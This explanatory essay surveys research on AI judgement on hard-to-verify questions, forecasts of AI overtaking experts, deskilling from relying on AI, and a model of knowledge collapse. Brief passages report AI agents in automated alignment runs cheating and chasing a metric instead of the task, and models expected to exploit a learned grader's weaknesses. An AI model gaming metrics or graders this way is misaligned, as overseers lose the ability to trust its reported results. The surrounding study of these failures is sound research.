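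Some of the failures have a fairly simple cause. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answered the same research question. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. Fable 5 got 69% of the other 74 pairs right, which implies it got only about four of these 18 right. Developers could probably correct that mistake more easily than a general lack of judgement.

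Models have also improved steadily on another test, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. It measures reasoning about questions that experiments cannot settle, mainly in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Most of the score depends on how closely a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments match experts' ratings. The rest depends on reasoning about decision problems and on consistency. For example, a model that gives a war a 20% chance should not give a war and a recession together a 30% chance. Guessing scores 0, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model could reach about 91 at most, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August, 73.6, and scores had been rising in roughly a straight line since late 2024.

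Yet Opus 5 did about as well as random guessing on the research proposals. Unless the small number of pairs explains this result, the two tests measure different skills. A reader can judge an objection to an argument largely from the text, but to judge a research proposal they have to predict what would happen if someone carried it out.

Other results fit this explanation. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. AI graders and PhD candidates then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. Graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 to his. In most cases they still thought Snyder's questions were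 more worth answering.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a larger test, in which six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as papers published in 2026, but rarely had the same concrete plans. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI ideas below the published work, and the gap was widest on likelihood of success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which is evidence against the hope that the models had found good opportunities that people missed.

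AI does much better when it can test its ideas. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight problems from AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The models and experts only proposed experiments, and a separate AI wrote the code and ran them, so programming skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert on each problem with less than half the computing time, on average (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, that ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, picking ones that are easy to check and give quick feedback.

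Chen, Wen and Kirchner found the same advantage in AI safety, the field in which the models judged proposals so badly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August, reports that AI agents found training methods that reduced all ten of the faults they were given to work on in small models. The faults, such as deception and flattery, can all be measured with public tests. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20%. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the higher figure is for the agents' best ideas after repeated testing and the lower one is an average. But the agents could test repeatedly because the target was measurable. In an earlier study, Anthropic's agents looked for a way to train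 a model well without correct labels. They recovered 97% of the performance that correct labels would have added, for about $18,000.

Forecasting lies somewhere between these cases. Everyone will eventually agree whether a ceasefire held until June, but nobody can score a forecast about it before then. The usual score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In October 2025, top human forecasters scored 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Models have changed too much since then for those scores to show who is ahead now, and the scores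 cover only questions that resolve fairly soon.

### Whether agreement with experts is a fair standard

Several of these tests count an AI as right when it agrees with experts. That makes sense only if the experts know something.

In the study of research proposals, experts at first agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by having researchers discuss their scores and then counting only the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Requiring a gap of at least two points in score raised it further. The test therefore covers the minority of comparisons on which experts have something like a shared view, because the others gave an AI almost nothing to match. The researchers had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussion. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the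 models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

Hall and Myers found that their human graders did not consistently agree on which political questions were better. They suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person chose it. If so, AI could not become better than people at choosing questions, but people's advantage would not come from greater accuracy.

The experts agree more on philosophical arguments. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', and it can reach only about 0.85 because the experts disagree with each other. However, one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so the score mostly measures agreement with her.

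A standard like this could still reveal an AI that was better than the experts, up to a point. Suppose each question has a right answer out of two, each expert is right with probability *p*, and the experts' errors are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If they agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. An AI that is right with probability *q* agrees with an expert with probability

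*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Fable 5's 60% agreement would then mean that it is right about 64% of the time. A perfect AI would score only 87%, because it would disagree with the experts whenever they were wrong, but that is still above the experts' own 77%.

Experts in a small field rarely make independent errors. If they share a mistaken view, they will agree with each other more often than their accuracy justifies, and an AI that avoids the mistake will score lower when graded on agreement with them. So agreement with experts is a reasonable test of whether AI has reached their level, but a poor test of progress beyond it.

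Outcomes would be a better standard if people could get them. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would collect citations fastest. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research. Jaffe and Sherburn scored models on real results, but only on problems that produce results within hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve.

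### How AI could catch up

Skill might carry over from fields where answers are easy to check to fields where they are hard to check. A model that has learned to look for flaws in its own proofs may also find flaws in an argument about pensions. Todd thinks this happens, and the steady rise on philosophical arguments and the sudden improvement in political study designs both fit his view. He also points to a set of realistic legal tasks, of which GPT-5.4 could complete none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 about 16% by November. None of this proves that the skill carried over, since developers may have trained the models on expert-rated work in those fields too.

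The newest models did not do better at judging research proposals, as they should have if general ability carried over reliably. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, reports that over about two years AI agents became much more accurate but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. Reliability here includes whether agents succeed on the same task every time and can tell when they have failed.

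Developers could also train a grader to imitate experts' ratings and use it in place of a proof checker. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a first step, in which researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on expert ratings of philosophical arguments. The training closed about half the gap between the model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much better judge. Before training, the model gave very high marks to 29% of the worthless AI-written arguments in one test set and 10% of the worthless human-written ones. After training, it gave such marks to none of them.

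The harder step is to train another model to earn high marks from such a grader. The researchers expect that model to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. Before training, the grader tended to favour bad AI-written arguments, which suggests one possible weakness. Training removed this bias only for arguments that nobody had written to fool this grader. A grader that learns from experts may also learn their mistakes.

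Outcome data could help models with questions that have clear but slow answers. One model can make thousands of forecasts at once, so it can collect more feedback in a year than a person does in a lifetime. Developers can also give a model only what people knew in 2015 and score it on what happened next, as long as its training data includes nothing later. The gap between models and people in forecasting was narrow by 2025, which is encouraging. But forecasting more elections doesn't give models more examples of great-power wars to learn from, and skill at predicting next month's events may not help much with a choice that matters in 30 years.

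Finally, people could use AI to help evaluate AI. One system could criticise an answer and another defend it before an expert decides. Discussion made the researchers' judgements of proposals more consistent, so a good artificial critic might do the same. But people may not be able to keep up with what AI produces. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research runs by AI agents at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often formed mistaken impressions. The agents also tended to miss the purpose of a task when they had a number to improve, and they sometimes cheated.

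*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a problem that would remain even if every AI agent were honest. Suppose a company uses hundreds of AI-written studies to estimate the chance that its next model is dangerous. The studies share assumptions and methods, and the agents that wrote them share training, so their errors are correlated. If the company treated the studies as independent, it would be far too confident in its estimate, even if no single piece of evidence was wrong. The paper acknowledges that human researchers make correlated mistakes too.

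A more speculative idea is to agree now that a much more capable AI will grade today's strategic advice in ten years, and meanwhile to train systems to predict its grades. That would work only if people could tell by then that the grader's judgement was reliable.

### How long people may stay ahead

The simplest way to estimate how long the human edge will last is to extend current trends. Todd calculates that AI will match human experts at rating philosophical arguments in the first half of 2028. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to approach the ceiling on the same test in about a year. Both estimates rely on much the same data, so the difference between them shows how rough such projections are. Models have not clearly improved on the research proposals, so there is no trend to extend there yet.

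In its November update, the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For that to happen, AI's judgement on hard-to-check questions would have to catch up very quickly. The forecast is based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so it depends heavily on whether better AI research quickly leads to better judgement elsewhere.

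Todd suggests this might happen if researchers discover algorithms that let AI learn from far less feedback. He thinks progress in that search is probably easy to check, so AI could find such algorithms in as little as a year. This would avoid the usual obstacle, because AI would not need any particular talent for philosophy or strategy to find them.

 

But researchers would still have to find out whether a model that learns faster from proofs also judges better where there are none. Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation depends on a similar carry-over, because it treats skill at experiments with quick feedback as a guide to the rest of AI research. When they put their estimate of AI's experimental skill into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a substitution they call naive, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

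Dwarkesh Patel, who asked in 2025 why AI had made no discoveries, has also changed his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. He therefore treats mathematics as a sign of what is coming in other fields, whereas the argument about feedback implies that mathematics is a special case.

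Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, published by Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation requires more than good judgement, so someone could accept that date and still expect people to lose their edge on hard-to-check questions years earlier.

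Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that AI is a "normal technology", as transformative as electricity but similarly slow to change how people work. He expects self-improving AI to become faster and more efficient, because speed and efficiency are easy to measure, but he doesn't expect the same for creativity, which he calls "the epitome of an unverifiable task". In July he said language models seemed nowhere close to finding the surprising connections between distant fields that people associate with great discoveries. OpenAI's October results, in which a model used one trick on two very different problems, have weakened that claim for mathematics.

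His argument about adaptation does not depend on it. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power. In software, he says, AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to build or taking responsibility for the result. By the same reasoning, the hospital committee might keep setting the budget long after the AI had become better at it. A long period of adaptation is therefore weak evidence that people's judgement still adds anything.

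The mathematician Daniel Litt has a different explanation for why AI is good at some things and bad at others. In an interview with Epoch AI before the autumn's proofs, he said that models were better than he was at proving inequalities but not very good at algebraic geometry or number theory, where they mostly searched the literature for something similar. He thought this was because some areas had more training data and because writing code helped more in some areas than in others. A proof is either valid or not in every branch of mathematics, so a lack of right answers cannot explain the difference.

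Litt thought the main obstacle in mathematics, as in other fields, was that models could not do work that takes a person six months. He would not be surprised to see them do good mathematical research once they could manage software projects of that size. Number theory was one of their weak subjects then, but their most famous result has since come in that field. People could lose their edge in history or public policy just as quickly if the length of the work is also what holds AI back there. But if the obstacle is poor feedback, the speed of progress in number theory is little guide to how long that edge will last.

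## How relying on AI changes people's ability to judge

People who rely on AI may get worse at judging for themselves. Forecasts of how long people will keep an edge over AI usually don't account for this, because they compare future models with people as they are now. For example, a physician who has spent 20 years approving the diagnoses of her hospital's AI system may be a less useful check on it than one who has spent those years diagnosing patients herself.

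People mostly get good at something by attempting it, making mistakes and working out what went wrong. They lose some of that learning when they hand the task to AI, though the effort saved can make this worthwhile. According to Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026), students who delegate mental work to AI may gain room to explore ideas, or may skip the struggle that helps them learn.

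Handing a task to AI is a worse trade when doing that task is how people learn to recognise a wrong answer. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) raises this concern about programming. Someone who supervises an AI programmer has to read its code and find out why it fails, and people learn to do that partly by fixing their own mistakes. If beginners let AI write and repair all their code, fewer people will be able to check the growing amount of code that AI writes.

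People use the word "deskilling" for several different problems. An experienced physician may lose a skill. A student who always has AI help during training may never acquire it. And a physician who still has the skill may not use it, because the system has already given her an answer. Retraining might help the first two, but it would do little for the third.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

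In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such software found adenomas without it.

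*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

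The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop, such as a change in the season or the mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who used AI software to find polyps and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the hospitals took it away. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed,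 a difference that chance could easily explain. Seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell back to 36.3% without it. Once adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first.

In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. For Norway's experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Norwegian results are therefore hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but they are compatible with a smaller loss. The comparison is rough, because the Norwegian doctors judged the size of polyps by eye and did not count confirmed adenomas. The software also didn't help the experienced Norwegians, who may have paid little attention to it. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the trial, which could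 have hidden a loss.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with AI and without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the software. They also mention an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on. If the Polish doctors had got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, they might have searched less thoroughly without it. The best-known example of a lost skill would then be partly a case of doctors not using a skill they still had.

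### Learning with the answers at hand

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign them to use AI or not. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this at a large high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students from about 50 classes. Some students practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some with neither.

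Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. A version that gave hints prevented this harm. Students using it solved 127% more practice problems but scored about the same on the test as those who had practised without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both AI groups were well ahead. The results come from one school and an early chatbot, and the sessions covered only a small part of the year's maths.

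Shen and Tamkin, who ran their trial at Anthropic, found a similar effect in adults who could already program. They asked 52 people to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged about 50% and the others about 65%. (The paper gives the difference as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%.) The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, so on average the AI users learned less without saving much time.

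Anthropic reports that the gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need to notice when an AI's code is wrong. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Screen recordings showed that four people had it write all the code, and they finished fastest but averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and scored 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may just have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it cannot show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of working with the library.

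It may be hard to get people to practise without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% still did after a stricter warning.

There are signs of the same problem in ordinary schoolwork. In a review of the evidence on AI in schools, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of a maths platform that American schools and colleges use. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems written in words than on problems with graphs, and the worded problems are easier to paste into a chatbot. Students also did worse on the worded problems, relative to the ones with graphs, in supervised tests. The researchers could not see whether students were using ChatGPT, but few other causes would affect only one type of problem.

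AI may also make learning shallower even when people aren't trying to avoid work. In 2025, Jin Ho Yun and Shiri Melumad published seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People researched an everyday subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, with either a language model or an ordinary web search, and then wrote advice about it. Those who used the language model put in less effort and wrote shorter, more generic advice, which other people found less helpful, even when both groups had seen the same facts. Presumably people learn something from having to fit scattered facts together. But the experiments mainly measured the advice, and someone who writes generic advice about gardening might still recognise a false claim about it.

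"Your Brain on ChatGPT", which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT released in June 2025, is much more famous than any of these studies but shows less. Its 54 participants wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while scalp sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and many could not quote from an essay they had just finished. This is reasonable evidence that they were less engaged in the writing, but not that their brains were damaged, since a person's brain would probably also do less during long division with a calculator. Only 18 people took part in a final session, in which the former ChatGPT users wrote unaided. Their connectivity was weaker than that of people who had written unaided from the start, but those people had already practised writing unaided for three sessions.

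### Accepting answers that people could have corrected

Even people with the necessary skill may not use it once they have seen an AI's answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from giving a tool a well-defined job, as people do with a calculator.

The three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used questions for which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult or ignore an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

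In the first experiment, the assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, so people missed questions they would have got right alone. Using the assistant also made them more confident, even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each question did not remove the effect. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the assistant, as were people who enjoyed thinking less.

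Orland's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that people accepted the assistant's wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, but The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* puts the acceptance rate at 80%.

This behaviour can be reasonable. If people gain 25 points when the assistant is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, they benefit on average as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. A good current model is right far more often than that on questions like these, so someone who accepts its answers will usually be right, as the track-record argument for deference implies.

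But the same person is a very poor check on the AI. In the earlier second-opinion example, a person who answered independently flagged 35 of the AI's 50 errors. Someone who saw the AI's answers first and overruled only 19.7% of the wrong ones would flag about ten.

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A review by Walker and colleagues describes an experiment by Islam and colleagues with 42 American students, in which those who had to answer first rated the AI as less credible than those who could use it freely. Answering first might also make people more alert to the AI's errors, but the reported finding covers only credibility ratings. In another experiment in the review, students who had to attempt a task before getting AI access learned no more than others. Answering first may therefore do more to keep people's opinions independent than to build their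 skills.

Wrong answers matter more in a hospital than in an online experiment with trick questions, but professionals can also be uncritical of AI output. In Turkey, researchers gave secondary-school teachers a general AI tool, and the teachers mainly used it to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Students' average test scores did not clearly change, but students of the weaker teachers did worse. The study does not show that the lack of revision caused this.

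### When AI improves people's own ability

The evidence that AI helps students is weaker than it looks. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) counts 39 reviews that combine the results of other studies, and all 39 report substantial benefits. But when Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, audited 14 of these reviews, he found impossible statistics and invented references. Many of the underlying studies did not measure what AI added to learning. One compared nursing students who had three hours a week of teaching with AI to students who had no study sessions.

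*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a stricter review published by Walker and colleagues in November 2026, found strong evidence about cause and effect in only 52 of 1,686 papers. Of the 868 most recent papers, 201 were randomised trials or close substitutes, but only 32 met the review's standard. Most of the newer studies concern college students. A few found that gains lasted up to a week, but none shows whether they last for years. This is a weak basis for decisions about whole school systems, including the bans that some districts have announced.

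The review finds that AI is more promising when it explains things or guides students' practice than when it does their work, although neither use helps consistently. In one of the more encouraging trials, Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn an unfamiliar technical topic. Those who used AI knew more than those who used traditional resources, immediately and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who had asked the AI for explanations than among those who had asked it for essay drafts.

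It is not yet clear what makes an AI tutor good. The Turkish experiment suggested that a tutor should withhold answers, but Cao and colleagues found that 199 American college students learned more when the AI gave the answer and an explanation at once than when it started with hints. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance may matter more than whether the tool withholds answers, and they note that teachers had provided the guidance in Turkey. In Taiwan, 770 high-school students took a five-month programming course, all using the same AI tutor. For some students, the software chose exercises according to how they were learning. They scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a test without AI than students who worked through a fixed sequence.

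The economist David Deming started 2026 as a pessimist and has since become more hopeful. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) classifies 49 of 75 studies as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or showing no effect, and 10 as negative. To check whether researchers were hiding unfavourable results, Deming looked at 14 studies that had been registered before data collection. Nine were positive, almost the same proportion as in the whole set. This check is weak because, with only 14 studies, the true proportion could be anywhere from about a third to nearly nine in ten.

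Deming still thinks that most classrooms handle AI in the worst way, by accepting it without guidance or by banning it without enforcing the ban. At Brown University, students in a course where AI was supposedly banned averaged 96% on a take-home exam. The professor then announced a supervised final exam. Many students dropped the course, and the average fell to 49%.

The board game Go provides the most encouraging long-term example. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and soon every professional could study with programs stronger than any person. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used such a program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The quality of professionals' moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after the programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these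 tended to be good. This before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement, and players may have memorised some of the better moves.

But Go professionals have a strong reason to learn from the program, because they have to play tournaments without it. The Turkish students also faced a test without AI, but they had only four sessions to work out how to study with a chatbot. The professionals had years to work out how to study with their program, and their living depended on it. The physician, by contrast, has her AI available when she sees patients, so she can do her job well day to day without learning from it.

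### Which lost skills matter

Many lost skills don't matter. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. Losing another skill may matter just as little if software is always available and always better at it.

The loss is serious when other people still rely on the person as a check. In the second-opinion example, the person was right 70% of the time, and finding each of the AI's errors took about nine checks. If the person's accuracy falls to 60%, finding each error takes about 14 checks, and at 50% it takes 20, which is no better than checking answers at random. The AI's own accuracy has not changed, so a hospital that looked only at how many patients received the right diagnosis might not notice the decline. It would have to test its doctors with the AI off, which is roughly what happened in Poland.

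Checking may need different skills from doing. Shen and Tamkin expect that programmers will have less need to remember the exact syntax of commands but will still need to read code, debug it and understand the concepts behind it. It is unclear whether people can learn to check work without having done it themselves. Two programmers scored 86% after letting AI write their code, which suggests that it is possible, but this is a very small sample.

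Some skills also matter because others depend on them. In the uneven scenario, the physician keeps her advantage over AI on hard-to-check questions about treatment. She may have learned to judge those by diagnosing thousands of patients and seeing how they fared. If AI takes over diagnosis, the next generation of doctors could lack the experience that made her judgement good, even though no machine can yet replace that judgement. We have little direct evidence on this because trainees who started with today's AI have not yet become senior doctors.

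Most of this would be unimportant if the skill became fully obsolete. But it takes years to train a physician who can diagnose unaided, and a hospital that let the skill die out too early could not quickly get it back. Keeping the skill alive can also put patients at risk, if a trainee's unaided diagnosis determines the treatment when a more accurate system is available. The hospital can avoid most of that risk by having trainees practise on old cases with known outcomes, or write down a diagnosis before they see the system's and then find out which was right.

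## How individual thinking feeds shared knowledge

A physician who works out a puzzling case learns what is wrong with her patient. She may also learn something other doctors can use, which she passes on to a colleague, a trainee or the readers of a journal. If the hospital's AI gives her the diagnosis, the patient is no worse off, but other doctors may miss out on what she would have learned by working it out herself.

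*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, under certain conditions, accurate AI advice can eventually destroy a society's general knowledge and leave everyone worse off, even though each person is right to take the advice.

### The knowledge-collapse model

In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the particular case. Each person estimates two quantities, one general and one about their own case, and in the simplest version succeeds only if both estimates are close enough to the truth. Each generation makes its decisions and passes its general knowledge on to the next.

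The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. With precision *P*, the chance of being close enough (within one unit) is

G(*P*) = 2Φ(√*P*) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each extra unit of precision helps less than the one before.

A person's effort, *e*, improves their knowledge of their own case. The precision of that knowledge is

*Y* = *Y*₀ + *ke* + *A*

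where *Y*₀ is what they know without trying, *k* is how much they learn per unit of effort and *A* is the precision of the AI's advice. As a by-product, their effort adds a little to the common stock of general knowledge, *X*. The next generation inherits

*X*′ = 1 / (*D* + 1/(*X* + *cNe*))

where *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *c* is how much each contributes per unit of effort and *D* is how much the world changes between generations. New diseases and drugs make old knowledge less useful, so each generation has to replace some of it. The AI's advice, *A*, adds to *Y* but not to *X*.

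People choose the effort that maximises their chance of success minus the cost of effort:

G(*X*) × G(*Y*) − *e*^α/α

At the best choice, the cost of a little more effort equals its benefit:

*e*^(α−1) = *k* × G(*X*) × g(*Y*)

Here g(*Y*) is the slope of G, or how much a little more precision would help. Better advice raises *Y*, which lowers the slope, so people make less effort. Greater general knowledge leads them to make more effort, because knowing the details of a case is more useful to someone who can interpret them. Nobody considers what their effort adds to shared knowledge, because one person's contribution is negligible.

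The stock can collapse if people respond sharply enough to incentives. The elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is the percentage by which effort falls when its benefit falls by 1%, and collapse is possible when it exceeds 4. When the stock *X* is small, G(*X*) is proportional to √*X*, so effort is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. Changes in the world remove an amount proportional to *X*². With an elasticity above 4, effort therefore falls faster than the losses it has to replace, and a small stock shrinks towards zero.

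If the elasticity is below 4, even a tiny stock of general knowledge recovers, although it settles at a lower level when AI is more accurate. If it is above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses it even without AI. More accurate AI raises the minimum the society needs to start with, and beyond some level of accuracy no starting stock is enough to prevent the loss.

### A numerical run

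The following values are only illustrative: *Y*₀ = 1, *k* = 4, *cN* = 1,000, *D* = 0.2 and α = 1.2, which gives an elasticity of 5. The first column shows how often someone who makes no effort would be right about their own case. The other columns show where a society ends up if it starts with plenty of general knowledge.

| Right about own case with no effort | Effort (no AI = 100) | Right about the general question | Right about own case | Right about both |
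|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.3% (no AI) | 100 | 97% | 77% | 74% |
| 84.3% | 7.5 | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| 88.6% | 0.5 | 75% | 89% | 66% |
| 91.7% | 0 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

Compared with having no AI, people are better off with the 84.3% AI but worse off with the 88.6% AI. At 89.3%, the long-run success rate drops abruptly from about 46% to zero.

Success falls as accuracy rises because someone who already has good advice gains little from slightly better advice, while losing a little more general knowledge does more damage as that knowledge becomes scarce.

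The damage also takes time to appear, so a study of the first generation to use AI would find only benefits. If the 91.7% AI is introduced to a society that has never had AI, the first generation succeeds 89% of the time, because it still has its predecessors' general knowledge. The second succeeds 81% of the time and the third 75%, about as often as people did without AI. Success falls to 70% in the fourth generation, 52% in the tenth and about 25% in the fiftieth.

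Better pooling of what people learn always helps in the model. If ten times as many people share their findings, the 91.7% AI no longer causes a collapse, and people succeed 79% of the time. But the tipping point rises only from 89.3% to 93.0%, since it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of people sharing.

The model also allows for AI that improves pooling itself. With these values, as AI becomes very accurate, each extra unit of AI precision would have to make pooling about 12 times as effective to offset the loss of effort.

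### How sharply people would cut their effort

The run's results depend heavily on the elasticity. With α = 2, the elasticity is 1, and the 91.7% AI reduces effort by 57% instead of almost eliminating it. General knowledge hardly changes, and success rises from 85% to 91%.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, an appraisal of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) call this elasticity the pivotal unknown because nobody has measured it. They expect it to vary by occupation. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be sued, and many take pride in their work, so they may keep learning even when a machine already answers well. Someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work has less reason to keep learning.

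An elasticity above 4 would be high for work in general, since most estimates of how working hours respond to pay are well below 1. But people can stop puzzling over a problem much more easily than they can change their working week.

Even with a low elasticity, success in the original model eventually approaches zero if AI accuracy keeps rising without limit and only human effort replenishes general knowledge. The elasticity determines whether the decline is gradual or abrupt.

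It would be hard to measure how effort responds to its benefits. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and counting what their members contribute publicly, but they admit that this would measure how contributions respond to AI instead. A programmer might think as hard as ever about a bug and just stop posting the solution. Surveys of hours spent thinking would miss the lost contribution, and counts of public posts would exaggerate the decline in effort.

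The model also assumes that everyone is alike and that each generation disappears before the next one acts. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that this leaves out people whose main work is passing on knowledge. Robbins draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argues that women past childbearing age helped shape human evolution by providing for the young. In every population studied, about a third of adult women are past that age and still productive. A senior physician who trains others is similar because she isn't teaching to solve a case of her own, so AI that solves cases gives her little reason to stop.

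Adding such people to the model adds a fixed amount to the general knowledge that each generation produces, so the stock can no longer fall to zero. In the numerical run, if teachers and senior experts keep contributing just 1% of what everyone contributed before AI, people with the 91.7% AI succeed 77% of the time, slightly more often than people without AI.

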